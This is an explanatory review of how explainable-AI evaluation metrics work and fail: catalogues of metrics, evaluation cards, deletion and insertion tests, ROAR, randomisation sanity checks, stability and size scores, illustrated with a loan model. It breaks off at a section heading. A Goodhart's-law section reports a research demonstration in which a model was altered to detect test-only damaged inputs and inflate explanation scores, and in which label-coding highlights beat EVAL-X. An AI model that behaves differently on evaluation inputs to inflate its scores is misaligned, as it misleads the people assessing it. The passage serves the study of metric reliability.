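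VXAI has no separate categories for composition, confidence, context or controllability. Dembinsky and colleagues consider context mostly covered by plausibility, and otherwise too dependent on the individual user to measure automatically. They exclude controllability partly because Nauta and colleagues measured it only through interaction with users. Both decisions make sense in a catalogue of automated metrics, but they leave VXAI, the larger catalogue, without a separate category for whether an explanation meets its user's needs.

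The third label is a level from I to V, according to how much the metric depends on, or interferes with, the model and data:

| Level | What the metric requires | Example for the loan model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The explanation and the input | Count the reasons given to the applicant | 13 |
| II | The model's outputs or internal activity | Check that the model would approve the person described in a counterfactual | 13 |
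| III | Altered inputs | Change her application slightly and see whether the explanation changes | 7 |
| IV | An altered model | Randomise the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes | 6 |
| V | Special data, models or experiments | Build files in which one known field decides every outcome | 2 |

Metrics at the first three levels can assess the explanation our applicant received. Metrics at levels IV and V test the explanation method under altered or artificial conditions, so a bank can use them to choose a method but not to check whether the applicant's letter is accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore consider these metrics more suitable for researchers than for organisations with a fixed model to explain.

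### Where the metrics cluster

Of the 41 groups, 18 target faithfulness directly and 3 do so partially. Others target plausibility (12), parsimony and continuity (5 or 6 each), coverage and consistency (2 each), and efficiency (1).

A property with few metrics doesn't necessarily need more. Researchers can measure efficiency, for example, by timing the method. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the large number of faithfulness metrics as a sign that researchers have no accepted way of measuring faithfulness. They also point out that one strong metric may capture a property better than many weak ones.

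The number of papers behind each group varies much more. The median is 5, but eight groups have only one paper and the largest has 119, all of which proposed comparing explanations with a known or expected answer. Dembinsky and colleagues list this group under both faithfulness and plausibility, which hides an important difference in where the answer comes from. If people supply it, for example by drawing a box around the bird in a photograph, a match is evidence only of plausibility. A match is some evidence of faithfulness if the researcher constructed the data so that one known field decides every outcome, provided that the model learned to use that field.

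Nauta and colleagues keep these two tests apart. They found about 60 papers that compared explanations with human expectations or domain knowledge and 18 that used constructed data, which suggests that the first test is much more common. If the proportions are similar in VXAI, most of its largest group for faithfulness measures plausibility instead.

Dembinsky and colleagues warn against treating human annotations as the model's reasons. A saliency map that always highlights the centre of a photograph can score well against these annotations whatever the model does, because people usually put the object in the middle.

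Metrics also cover some kinds of explanation better than others. Published work directly supports using 25 groups of metrics for feature attributions, 15 for examples, 11 for surrogates, 6 for concepts and only 2 for text. Dembinsky and colleagues believe that researchers could adapt 15 more groups to text, but no published work has validated those uses. The shortage matters because text explanations include those written by large language models. Researchers often score a text explanation by how many words or phrases it shares with one written by a person, which Nauta and colleagues classify as a test of coherence. A fluent explanation that gives a false reason for refusing a loan could therefore score well.

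### What the VXAI counts leave open

The 119 papers in the largest group each proposed a metric or a variant of one. Dembinsky and colleagues left out papers that only reused an existing metric, because including them would have made the review unmanageable. Their counts therefore measure how often researchers propose metrics rather than use them, so a group with one paper could contain a metric that hundreds of other papers have adopted.

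They also did not test the metrics against one another. A bank could use their catalogue to find the 18 groups that target faithfulness, but not to learn which ones would give similar results on its loan model, or which to trust if the results conflict. Some researchers combine several scores into one, but Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this.

Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a bank may not know whether an attribution that scores 0.7 is good. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing the score with that of a simple or random baseline, such as an attribution that assigns its points at random. This comparison can expose a worthless method, but beating a random baseline is too low a standard to show that a method is good enough for a lending decision.

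A high score on one property can also be easy to get. A method that explained every refusal with the words "card use" would score perfectly on parsimony, consistency and continuity, because its explanations would be short, would never vary between runs and would be the same for similar applicants. But they would reveal nothing about any particular decision. Dembinsky and colleagues use a similar example to argue that researchers should measure several properties together and treat faithfulness as the foundation. They rank continuity and consistency next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus, but accept that the order may change with the application.

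Nauta and colleagues would go further and train models to score well on the metrics, which they see as the most promising direction for the field. Dembinsky and colleagues worry that a metric stops being a reliable test once someone optimises for it. Many counterfactual methods already search for the smallest change that would alter a decision. If researchers then evaluate the results by the size of the change, a good score mainly shows that the search worked. Training on a metric may still improve the explanations, but researchers would need a different measure to find out.

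### One name, several calculations

*Evaluation Metrics for XAI* (Kadir, Mosavi and Sonntag, 2023) reviews 70 studies selected from 6,122 articles on explainable AI. It concludes that explanation methods are hard to compare because many researchers propose their own metrics and the field lacks defined terminology.

This happens in Kadir and colleagues' own review, which uses "sensitivity" in three ways. In one passage, it means the effect of input features on the model's output. In another, it means the effect of different explanations on the model's output. Their formula defines it as the rate at which the explanation changes when an input changes by a tiny amount.

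Suppose our applicant's card use rises by one percentage point. If her score falls sharply, sensitivity is high in the first sense, and the bank has learned something about its model. If her score barely moves but the main reason for refusal changes from card use to the missed payment, sensitivity is high in the third sense, and the explanation is probably unstable. The second sense is hard to apply to explanations produced after a decision, because they don't change the model's output. A paper that reports "high sensitivity" without defining it might be describing a fault in the explanation or a fact about the model.

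In *Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI*, Pawlicki, Pawlicka and colleagues (2024) reviewed metrics with cybersecurity in mind and tried a selection of them on several explanation methods. They conclude that the growing number of metrics helps people understand AI systems but also brings duplication, ineffective metrics and confusion. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, they identified close to a hundred metrics and found papers that used the same name for different calculations or different names for the same property.

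Even metrics in the same carefully defined group can give opposite results. The online version of VXAI describes metrics for whether a method gives the same explanation when run repeatedly. Some researchers count the share of runs with identical explanations, and others measure how much the explanations vary. Suppose ten runs each attribute a slightly different number of points to card use, all between 24.9 and 25.1. The method fails completely on the first measure because no two explanations are identical, but it is almost perfect on the second. For a loan officer, the second result is surely more sensible.

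One response is to define the properties more strictly. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) offers formal definitions based on another systematic review and applies them to LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods. Formal definitions would remove much of the ambiguity if researchers agreed on one set, but until they do, each new framework also adds terms that have to be matched to those already in use.

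### The Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova take a different approach in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. They want researchers who propose a metric to fill in a standard form saying what it measures and when it fails. They base the form on five faults that they identified in their comparison of eleven surveys:

- Researchers introduce metrics without saying which properties they target.
- They report results without specifying the context in which those results are valid.
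- Few of them test a new metric's sensitivity or stability when they first propose it.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- They don't consistently provide code, and many metrics exist only as definitions.

These faults are consistent with what the other reviewers found. But Gipiškis and Kurasova don't say how they chose the eleven surveys or how many metrics have each fault, so their list is more useful as a record of known problems than as a measure of how common they are. The surveys also differ. Gipiškis and Kurasova conclude that automated tests dominate, but they report that the survey by Mohseni and colleagues found that the evaluation literature mostly measures how well people and AI perform tasks together.

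The Evaluation Card has twelve fields in four sections. Researchers first name the metric, its target properties and its level of evaluation (one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories). They then describe the models, data and explanations it applies to, and the assumptions it makes. In the third section, they cover code, validation, known failures and "gaming risk", which is how a method could score well without improving the property. In the last, they compare the metric with others, explain which one to prefer when they conflict, and list the metric's limitations.

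Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in a card for deletion AUC, a common metric for feature attributions. The researcher removes inputs in steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under a curve of the model's confidence. They list faithfulness as the property being measured and warn that removing inputs can create data unlike the model's training data. A method could therefore score well by choosing inputs whose removal disrupts the model, whether or not the original decision depended on them. The metric can also fail when two inputs carry similar information, because the model can still use the one that remains. These warnings would help a reader who knew only that a method had "good faithfulness".

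The example also shows that the form lacks a field for whether a high or low score is better. If an attribution correctly identifies the important inputs, the model's confidence should fall quickly as the researcher removes them, leaving a small area under the curve, so a low score is normally good. Yet Gipiškis and Kurasova describe gaming as a way to get a high score, and say that similar inputs can make the score too low. This makes sense only if they have reversed the scale.

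They argue for the card mainly on practical grounds. Researchers could add it as an appendix with little extra work, and it doesn't require any particular metric or kind of test. The card follows model cards and datasheets, standard forms that many researchers already use to document AI models and datasets. If the cards were machine-readable, reviewers could also search and compare metrics without reconstructing the details from each paper.

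The difficulty is getting researchers to use the card. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. A language model could draft factual fields such as the metric's name, while the researchers would write the fields that require judgement, including gaming risk. They think a requirement enforced by peer reviewers would probably work best. They haven't tested whether the card changes what researchers report, and researchers who propose a metric have little incentive to explain how it could be gamed.

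Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card can't settle which properties matter, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. The card is also meant only for papers that introduce a metric, so someone who applies an existing metric to a new loan model would not have to complete one, even though the choice of model and data can change what the score means.

The card's field for validation evidence covers sensitivity, stability and correlation with related metrics, but not whether explanations with better scores help anyone. Stating the level of evaluation should discourage researchers from drawing conclusions about people from an automated score, but a card could be complete even if no one had compared the metric's scores with users' performance.

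## How the common automated metrics work

Many automated metrics belong to a few families. The most commonly proposed ones compare an explanation with a known answer, delete the inputs it ranks highest, or measure its size. Others retrain the model without the highest-ranked inputs, randomise the model's parameters, or change the input slightly to see whether the explanation changes too. Each of these gives good scores to some bad explanations, and researchers can usually work out which ones.

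### Comparison with a known answer

For a saliency map, the known answer is usually a box or outline that somebody has drawn around the object in a photograph. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Another option is intersection over union. The researcher keeps only the map's pixels above some brightness, then divides the overlap between the map and the box by the total area they cover together. If the box contains 400 pixels, the map highlights 500, and 300 are in both, the score is 300/600 = 0.5.

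The two metrics can give different results. A map that highlights 100 pixels, all inside the box, is a hit in the pointing game but scores 100/400 = 0.25 for overlap. The overlap score is low because the map doesn't fill the box, although the model may have needed only the bird's beak.

Comparing an explanation with boxes drawn by people measures its plausibility, because the people who drew the boxes didn't know what the model used. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If a network recognises the car partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but counts as a miss. The scores are most misleading when a model has learned something nobody expected, which is also when people most need a faithful explanation.

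Constructed data avoids this problem, but the answer key can still be wrong about which fields the model uses. Suppose a researcher builds loan files in which only an applicant's regular spending decides whether she repays. One field records her total spending, which is regular spending plus a random one-off amount, and another records the one-off amount. The one-off amount alone carries no information about repayment, but a good model will still use it, because subtracting it from the total gives regular spending. If the answer key lists only total spending, an attribution that correctly names both fields will score lower than it should.

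Researchers can avoid this by testing explanation methods on models simple enough to read directly, so the correct explanation is known. Dembinsky and colleagues list these tests as a separate group of metrics. The tests only cover models that people can understand without an explanation method.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion AUC because they wanted a test that didn't involve human judgement. They reasoned that if the highlighted pixels caused a decision, replacing them with a neutral value should change it. If x₀ is the original input and xₖ is the input after k of its n features have been replaced, then

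area = (1/n) × the sum, for k = 1 to n, of ½ [f(xₖ₋₁) + f(xₖ)]

A smaller area is better, because it means that the score fell early.

Suppose a bank's model is f = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.2 × account age, and an applicant has a value of 1 for each input, so she scores 1.0. One attribution ranks income first, then savings, then account age. Another ranks savings first, then account age, then income. A researcher can replace each input with either 0 or the average for the bank's applicants, which is 0.9 for income, 0.2 for savings and 0 for account age.

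| Order of removal | Replacement | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, account age | 0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 |
| Savings, account age, income | 0 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.57 |
| Income, savings, account age | Average | 1.0, 0.95, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Savings, account age, income | Average | 1.0, 0.76, 0.56, 0.51 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the average heights of the three steps are 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10, so the area is 1.2/3 = 0.40. The model, the applicant and the two attributions are the same in both tests, but the order that starts with income scores better when the replacement is 0, and the order that starts with savings scores better when the replacement is the average.

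The result changes because her income is close to average. Replacing it with 0 lowers her score by 0.5, but replacing it with the average, 0.9, lowers it by only 0.05. Replacing her savings with the average lowers it by 0.24. In a model like this one, which adds up its weighted inputs, removing an input lowers the score by its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement. The best possible order ranks the inputs by how much removing each one lowers the score.

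Replacing inputs with zero is appropriate for asking how much of her score comes from each input in total, and replacing them with the average is appropriate for asking what distinguishes her from other applicants. A deletion score reported without the replacement value is therefore incomplete. The choice can also decide a comparison between methods, because an attribution has an advantage when it is calculated relative to the same value, zero or the average, that the test uses as the replacement.

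Images have no obviously neutral value to replace deleted pixels with. Petsiuk and colleagues set them to a constant rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, the reverse test, they started from a blurred image and restored the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. They avoided a plain background because the restored region can look like an object against it. The classifier may see an oval region as a balloon, for example. They also note that starting from a blurred image gave every method a higher score.

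In the loan model, the insertion test gives no information beyond the deletion test. With a replacement value of 0, the areas under the two curves always add up to 1, so the order that starts with income scores 0.40 for deletion and 0.60 for insertion. The tests give different information only when inputs interact.

Suppose two credit agencies each rate an applicant's risk from 0 to 1, and the bank's model uses the higher rating, so f = max(a, b). Both agencies rate her at 1. The file also contains an input c, the day of the week, which the model ignores. Replacing inputs with 0 gives these results:

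| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| a, c, b | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| c, a, b | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Removing a alone doesn't change the output, because b is still 1. Deletion therefore gives the same score to an attribution that identifies only one of the two ratings as to one that ranks the day of the week first. Insertion scores those two differently, but its score doesn't show whether an attribution also identifies the other rating. Deletion mainly tests whether the top inputs are necessary for the output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

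*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* recommends prioritizing deletion when the goal is to find inputs the model needs, as in a safety audit. Deletion would also suit our applicant, whose risk score will fall only if both ratings are lowered.

Redundancy also makes scores hard to compare between models. The best possible order for max(a, b) has a deletion area of 0.50. If the model used only a, the best area would be 0.17, so the attribution for max(a, b) would look about three times worse even though both were perfect.

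*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours saliency maps that pick out small, sharp regions, while insertion favours maps that are more spread out. It argues that deletion is the better metric because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one, in this case completely black. The argument is reasonable, but the paper also introduces an explanation method that does best on deletion.

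Both tests also create unnatural inputs, such as an applicant with no income, large savings and an account opened today. If her score drops sharply, income may have been important, or the model may behave unpredictably on such an unusual input.

### Removing inputs and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested how much of the fall in accuracy comes from unnatural inputs. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard dataset. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network lost about 63 of the 76 percentage points because it had not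 been trained on such images.

Their metric, ROAR (remove and retrain), corrects for this. The researcher uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in both the training and test sets, and replaces a fraction t of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. A new network then learns from the altered training images, starting from random parameters, and the researcher measures its accuracy on the altered test images:

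ROAR(t) = test accuracy after removing the top fraction t and retraining

A sharper fall in accuracy is meant to indicate a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, which required 540 altered datasets and five newly trained networks for each. They included random rankings and an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using the model.

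Three widely used methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings or the edge detector. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But squaring the attributions before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, produced rankings far better than random.

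These results show that the three methods were poor at finding the pixels whose removal lowers a retrained network's accuracy. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the retrained network is not the one being explained. Suppose the bank's model refuses people because of their postcodes. The researcher removes the postcode and retrains the model, which learns to make almost the same predictions from card use. Accuracy hardly changes, so ROAR gives a poor score to an attribution that correctly identified the postcode. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the more general point that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those of a particular model.

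Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ. They argue that if accuracy falls, the missing inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't fall, either the model never used those inputs or other inputs carry the same information. They recommend removing different fractions of the input, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy of that information is removed.

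"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested ROAR on data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. The paper fitted a simple linear model and removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. The paper concluded that deletion without retraining had given a good score to a completely incorrect ranking, and that ROAR had correctly shown the ranking to be wrong.

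However, the formula for the data adds a shared source of noise to all 16 inputs. A linear model fitted to such data will generally use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel the noise in the other four, just as the loan model subtracted one-off spending. The original model did depend on those 12 inputs, so ordinary deletion correctly showed a fall when they were removed. ROAR also correctly showed that a new model could do without them. The experiment illustrates the difference between the two tests well, but it doesn't establish that ROAR is the better measure of faithfulness.

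Retraining may also favour maps that highlight compact regions. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a new network can often infer scattered missing pixels from those around them. The most successful methods appeared to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels spread more widely. Some of the successful methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the region removed, whether or not the original network relied on all of it.

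### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test to detect methods that return much the same explanation for every model. The researcher makes a saliency map for a trained network with parameters θ, replaces the parameters with random ones, θ′, and makes another map for the same image x. The metric is the similarity between the two maps:

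similarity = s(E(x, θ), E(x, θ′))

Here E is the explanation method and s is a similarity measure, such as the correlation between the two pixel rankings. If the maps are very similar, the method is insensitive to what the network has learned and is therefore unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and separately randomised each layer on its own. In a related test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise them. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, a useful explanation method should produce different maps for this network than for one trained on the real labels.

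The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the network's score, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps from both versions did not change however much of the network was random, and they looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector. An analyst who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could easily mistake it for what led the network to identify a bird.

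For integrated gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The bird was still visible in the maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several groups of layers, and the maps stayed similar to the originals when the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. When the comparison kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reported that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation.

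A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. A method that drew random noise, with new noise each time, would pass easily because no two of its maps would be alike. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrate this mathematically for SSIM, a common measure of similarity between images. One of the two terms multiplied together in SSIM is

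(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which leaves only C on top and makes the similarity very low. Researchers who rank methods by this test may therefore be ranking them partly by how noisy they are.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. When a researcher randomises only the upper layers, the lower ones still process the image as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. They observed this in a network with randomised upper layers. In another network, whose connections let signals skip layers, randomising a layer left many output scores close to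 their original pattern. The model had changed less than is assumed in the test, so its explanation should have changed less too.

This objection applies to partial randomisation, not to a method whose maps stay the same when every layer is random. But even that result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network, so guided backpropagation may have failed the original test partly because of the task. The randomisation test is useful for finding methods whose maps do not depend on the model in a given setting, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

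### Stability under small changes

Stability metrics test continuity by measuring how far an explanation e moves when the researcher changes the input slightly, for example by adding a little noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym. One common form is

instability = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

where ‖ ‖ denotes distance. Some researchers use the average instead of the largest value, which can hide a rare but severe change. In either case, a low value is supposed to mean that people can rely on the explanation.

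A constant explanation is perfectly stable, because e(x) and e(x′) are identical and the numerator is 0. The calculation doesn't use the model's output, so the score doesn't reflect that the explanation is false.

A faithful explanation can also score badly. In the model described earlier, which uses the higher of two risk ratings, an applicant with ratings of 0.51 and 0.50 gets the same risk score, 0.51, as an applicant with ratings of 0.50 and 0.51. The first agency's rating decides the result for the first applicant, so an attribution based on the gradient is (1, 0). For the second applicant, it is (0, 1). The distance between the attributions is 100 times the distance between the applicants, so the explanation appears extremely unstable, even though it correctly shows that the model switched from one rating to the other. An attribution that always split the responsibility equally would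 have an instability of 0 but would be wrong about both applicants.

Researchers sometimes test only changes that leave the model's prediction the same, to avoid penalising an explanation for following a change in the output. This wouldn't help here, because the two predictions are the same. To know whether the explanation should have changed, the researcher would need to know whether the model's reasoning had changed, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

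The result also depends on which changes count as small. An extra £100 of income is a small change, but it's less clear whether one more missed payment is, since a person can't miss a hundredth of a payment. If the researcher measures income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the number representing the same change is a thousand times larger, so the measured instability falls.

### Size of the explanation

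The simplest metrics of size count something. Researchers count the rules in a surrogate, the words in a text explanation, or the inputs to which an attribution gives more than a minimum weight:

size = the number of inputs i for which |eᵢ| > τ

where τ is the minimum. A low count is meant to show that an explanation is easy to understand. The original applicant's attribution gave 25 points to card use, 20 to the missed payment and −5 to her time in the same job. Its size is 3 if τ is 0, but 2 if τ is 10.

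A researcher can avoid choosing a minimum by using entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. If pᵢ is each input's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The shares here are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of about 1.36. Putting all the weight on card use would give 0, and dividing it equally among the three would give about 1.58. So the attribution that mentions only card use scores best, even though it leaves out a missed payment that lost her 20 points.

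Entropy also penalises accurate explanations of complicated models. If a model gives ten inputs equal influence, an accurate attribution gets the worst possible entropy for ten inputs. Some versions of the metric allow for this by counting only the items beyond an acceptable length k, as max(0, size − k). If k were 4, the bank could give four reasons without penalty, but someone still has to find out how many reasons applicants can cope with.

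The size of a counterfactual can mean its sparsity, which is the number of inputs that would have to change, or its proximity, which is how far they would have to move in total. Telling an applicant to earn £15,000 more is sparser than telling her to earn £3,000 more and reduce her card use slightly, but the second option may well be closer to her present situation. That depends on how the researcher converts pounds and card use to a common scale. Dembinsky and colleagues note that the choice of distance measure can greatly affect the results.

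### When the metric becomes the target

Dembinsky and colleagues base their worry about optimising for metrics on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it.

Counterfactual methods are a common example. A typical one searches for the input x′ that is closest to the applicant's own input x among those the model would approve:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to the model approving x′

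The researcher then reports the average of d(x, x′) as evidence that the method gives good advice. Suppose an applicant needs 5 more points, and each unit of income adds 2 points while each unit of savings adds 1. One method minimises the sum of the changes and recommends adding 2.5 units of income and no savings. Another minimises the straight-line distance and recommends adding 2 units of income and 1 of savings.

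| Method | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises the sum | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minimises straight-line distance | 3.0 | 2.24 |

Each method scores best on the distance it was built to minimise, as it must if its search works. The table doesn't show which advice the applicant would find easier to follow.

A more independent test is to train other models on the same data and check whether they would also approve the applicant after the recommended changes. This can reveal a counterfactual that exploits a quirk of one model. But the applicant needs approval from the bank's model, so advice that fails this test can still be correct.

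Evaluations of attribution methods can be circular in a less obvious way, when the method resembles the metric used to test it. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the deletion and insertion metrics, hides random parts of an image and gives each pixel the average score the model returns when that pixel is visible. The metrics also hide or reveal pixels and record the model's score. Because the method and the metrics are similar, though not identical, RISE's good results are less surprising than they would be on an unrelated test.

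Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far someone could push such scores on purpose. They studied two metrics for explanations that highlight words in a text. If x is the full text, e is the highlighted words and f is the model's confidence in its original prediction, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

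Higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because Hsia and colleagues reverse the usual sign of sufficiency. For example, if a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

They trained a second network to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them. It passed complete texts to the original model. If the highlighted words were missing, it set the confidence in the original prediction to 0, and if only those words remained, it set the confidence to 1. In the example, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value.

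On a set of film reviews, this raised one method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's accuracy. The predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed essentially the same. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above LIME's 0.38 without the trick.

Hsia and colleagues changed the model's behavior only on damaged texts that no real user would submit. Even if the metrics measured the changed model correctly, the higher scores didn't reflect how it handled ordinary reviews. The experiment required a deliberate attack and isn't evidence that researchers have inflated their published scores in this way.

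Training on damaged texts doesn't fully solve the problem either. EVAL-X, another set of metrics, uses a separate model trained on texts with random words missing, so that incomplete texts resemble its training data. EVAL-X measures how well this model can predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores with two simple methods that used the choice of words as a code for the label. For example, a method could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Someone who knew the code could recover the prediction but would learn nothing about why the model made it.

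## Experiments that test the metrics themselves

A worked example can show that a metric gives a bad explanation a good score, but not how much this matters when researchers compare real methods. Some researchers have therefore run several metrics on the same explanations to check whether the scores agree, whether small disturbances change them, and whether they predict how well people perform. The largest of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use images.

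### Two deletion tests with opposite results

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, and it reached 86% accuracy. They made saliency maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods, including SHAP and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value). They added an edge detector as a baseline because its output does not depend on the network.

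They scored the maps with the usual deletion test, which removes the most relevant pixels first, and a reversed version, which removes the least relevant first. In the reversed test, the network's confidence should fall slowly if the map is good. A third metric removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting fall in confidence. For every metric, they removed pixels by replacing them with either the dataset's average colour or a random one.

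Deleting the most relevant pixels first should rank the methods similarly to deleting the least relevant first, but the two tests gave opposite rankings. When deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient × input ranked best on the first test and worst on the second, where the edge detector was one of the top two. The replacement colour also affected the ranking. With random colours, SHAP overtook gradient × input when the most relevant pixels were deleted first.

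Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal partly to the images. Maps that resemble edge detection give low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, and painting those blocks with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Painting over an edge changes its contrast but doesn't remove it. The other cause they give is negative attributions, which gradient × input and SHAP both produce. The least-relevant-first test removes the most negative pixels first, and these methods did worse on it than a random order. However, they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less.

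The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means a metric ranks the methods identically for every image, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. The single-pixel metric scored at most 0.18.

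A low alpha means that the method with the best average score may not give the best map for the next image. A bank that chose an attribution method by its average score would have the same problem with its next applicant. A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, since one method may be better for images of frogs and another for images of trucks.

Scores on the two deletion orders had correlations between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the explanation method. A high score is good on one test and bad on the other, so a positive correlation means the tests conflict, unless the researchers reversed one scale first, which they don't mention doing. This conflict would arise if some photographs were easier to disrupt, so that confidence fell quickly whichever pixels were deleted first.

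Tomsett and colleagues present all this as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, and don't claim that it holds for other networks.

### Reliability without validity

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that nobody can check whether a metric measures faithfulness correctly without knowing the true explanation. Researchers can still check whether the metric behaves consistently. A consistent metric is reliable but may not be valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high.

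Their test, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the image or the network's parameters. If the disturbance is too small to alter the prediction, a metric's scores should hardly change and the explanation methods should keep their ranks. If it is large enough to alter the prediction, the scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus rates the metric from 0 to 1 on each of these four requirements and averages the ratings to get an overall score.

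Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two for each of five properties, on four image datasets. On ImageNet, average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and they report that no metric performed optimally.

A perfect 1 was hardly possible, though, because one of the four numbers is the average p-value from a test of whether a small disturbance changed the scores. If the changes are just noise, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, so even an excellent metric would normally get about 0.88 overall. Most of the metrics scored close to 0.5 on this component.

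The result for Faithfulness Correlation is more worrying. This metric compares attributions with the effect of removing random groups of inputs. When it was used to rank three explanation methods on ImageNet, about 34% of the ranks stayed the same after a small disturbance in one test and 33% in the other. Shuffling three methods at random would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so the metric did no better than chance. Pixel flipping, a faithfulness metric based on deletion, kept about 71% of its ranks and had the highest overall average of the ten metrics. Hedström and colleagues conclude that faithfulness metrics rank methods inconsistently, but on ImageNet pixel flipping was much more consistent than Faithfulness Correlation.

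The pointing game had a different fault. Fewer than 20% of its scores got worse after a large disturbance, and in one of the two tests fewer than 3% did. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the boxes are the cause, because when a box takes up much of the photograph, the brightest point of even a very poor map will often fall inside it.

A metric can pass these tests and still be useless. For example, a "faithfulness score" could ignore the explanation and return the network's confidence in its original prediction. This score would barely change after a small disturbance and would fall after a large one, so it should do well on the tests. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability doesn't imply validity.

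### Twenty metrics and seventeen methods

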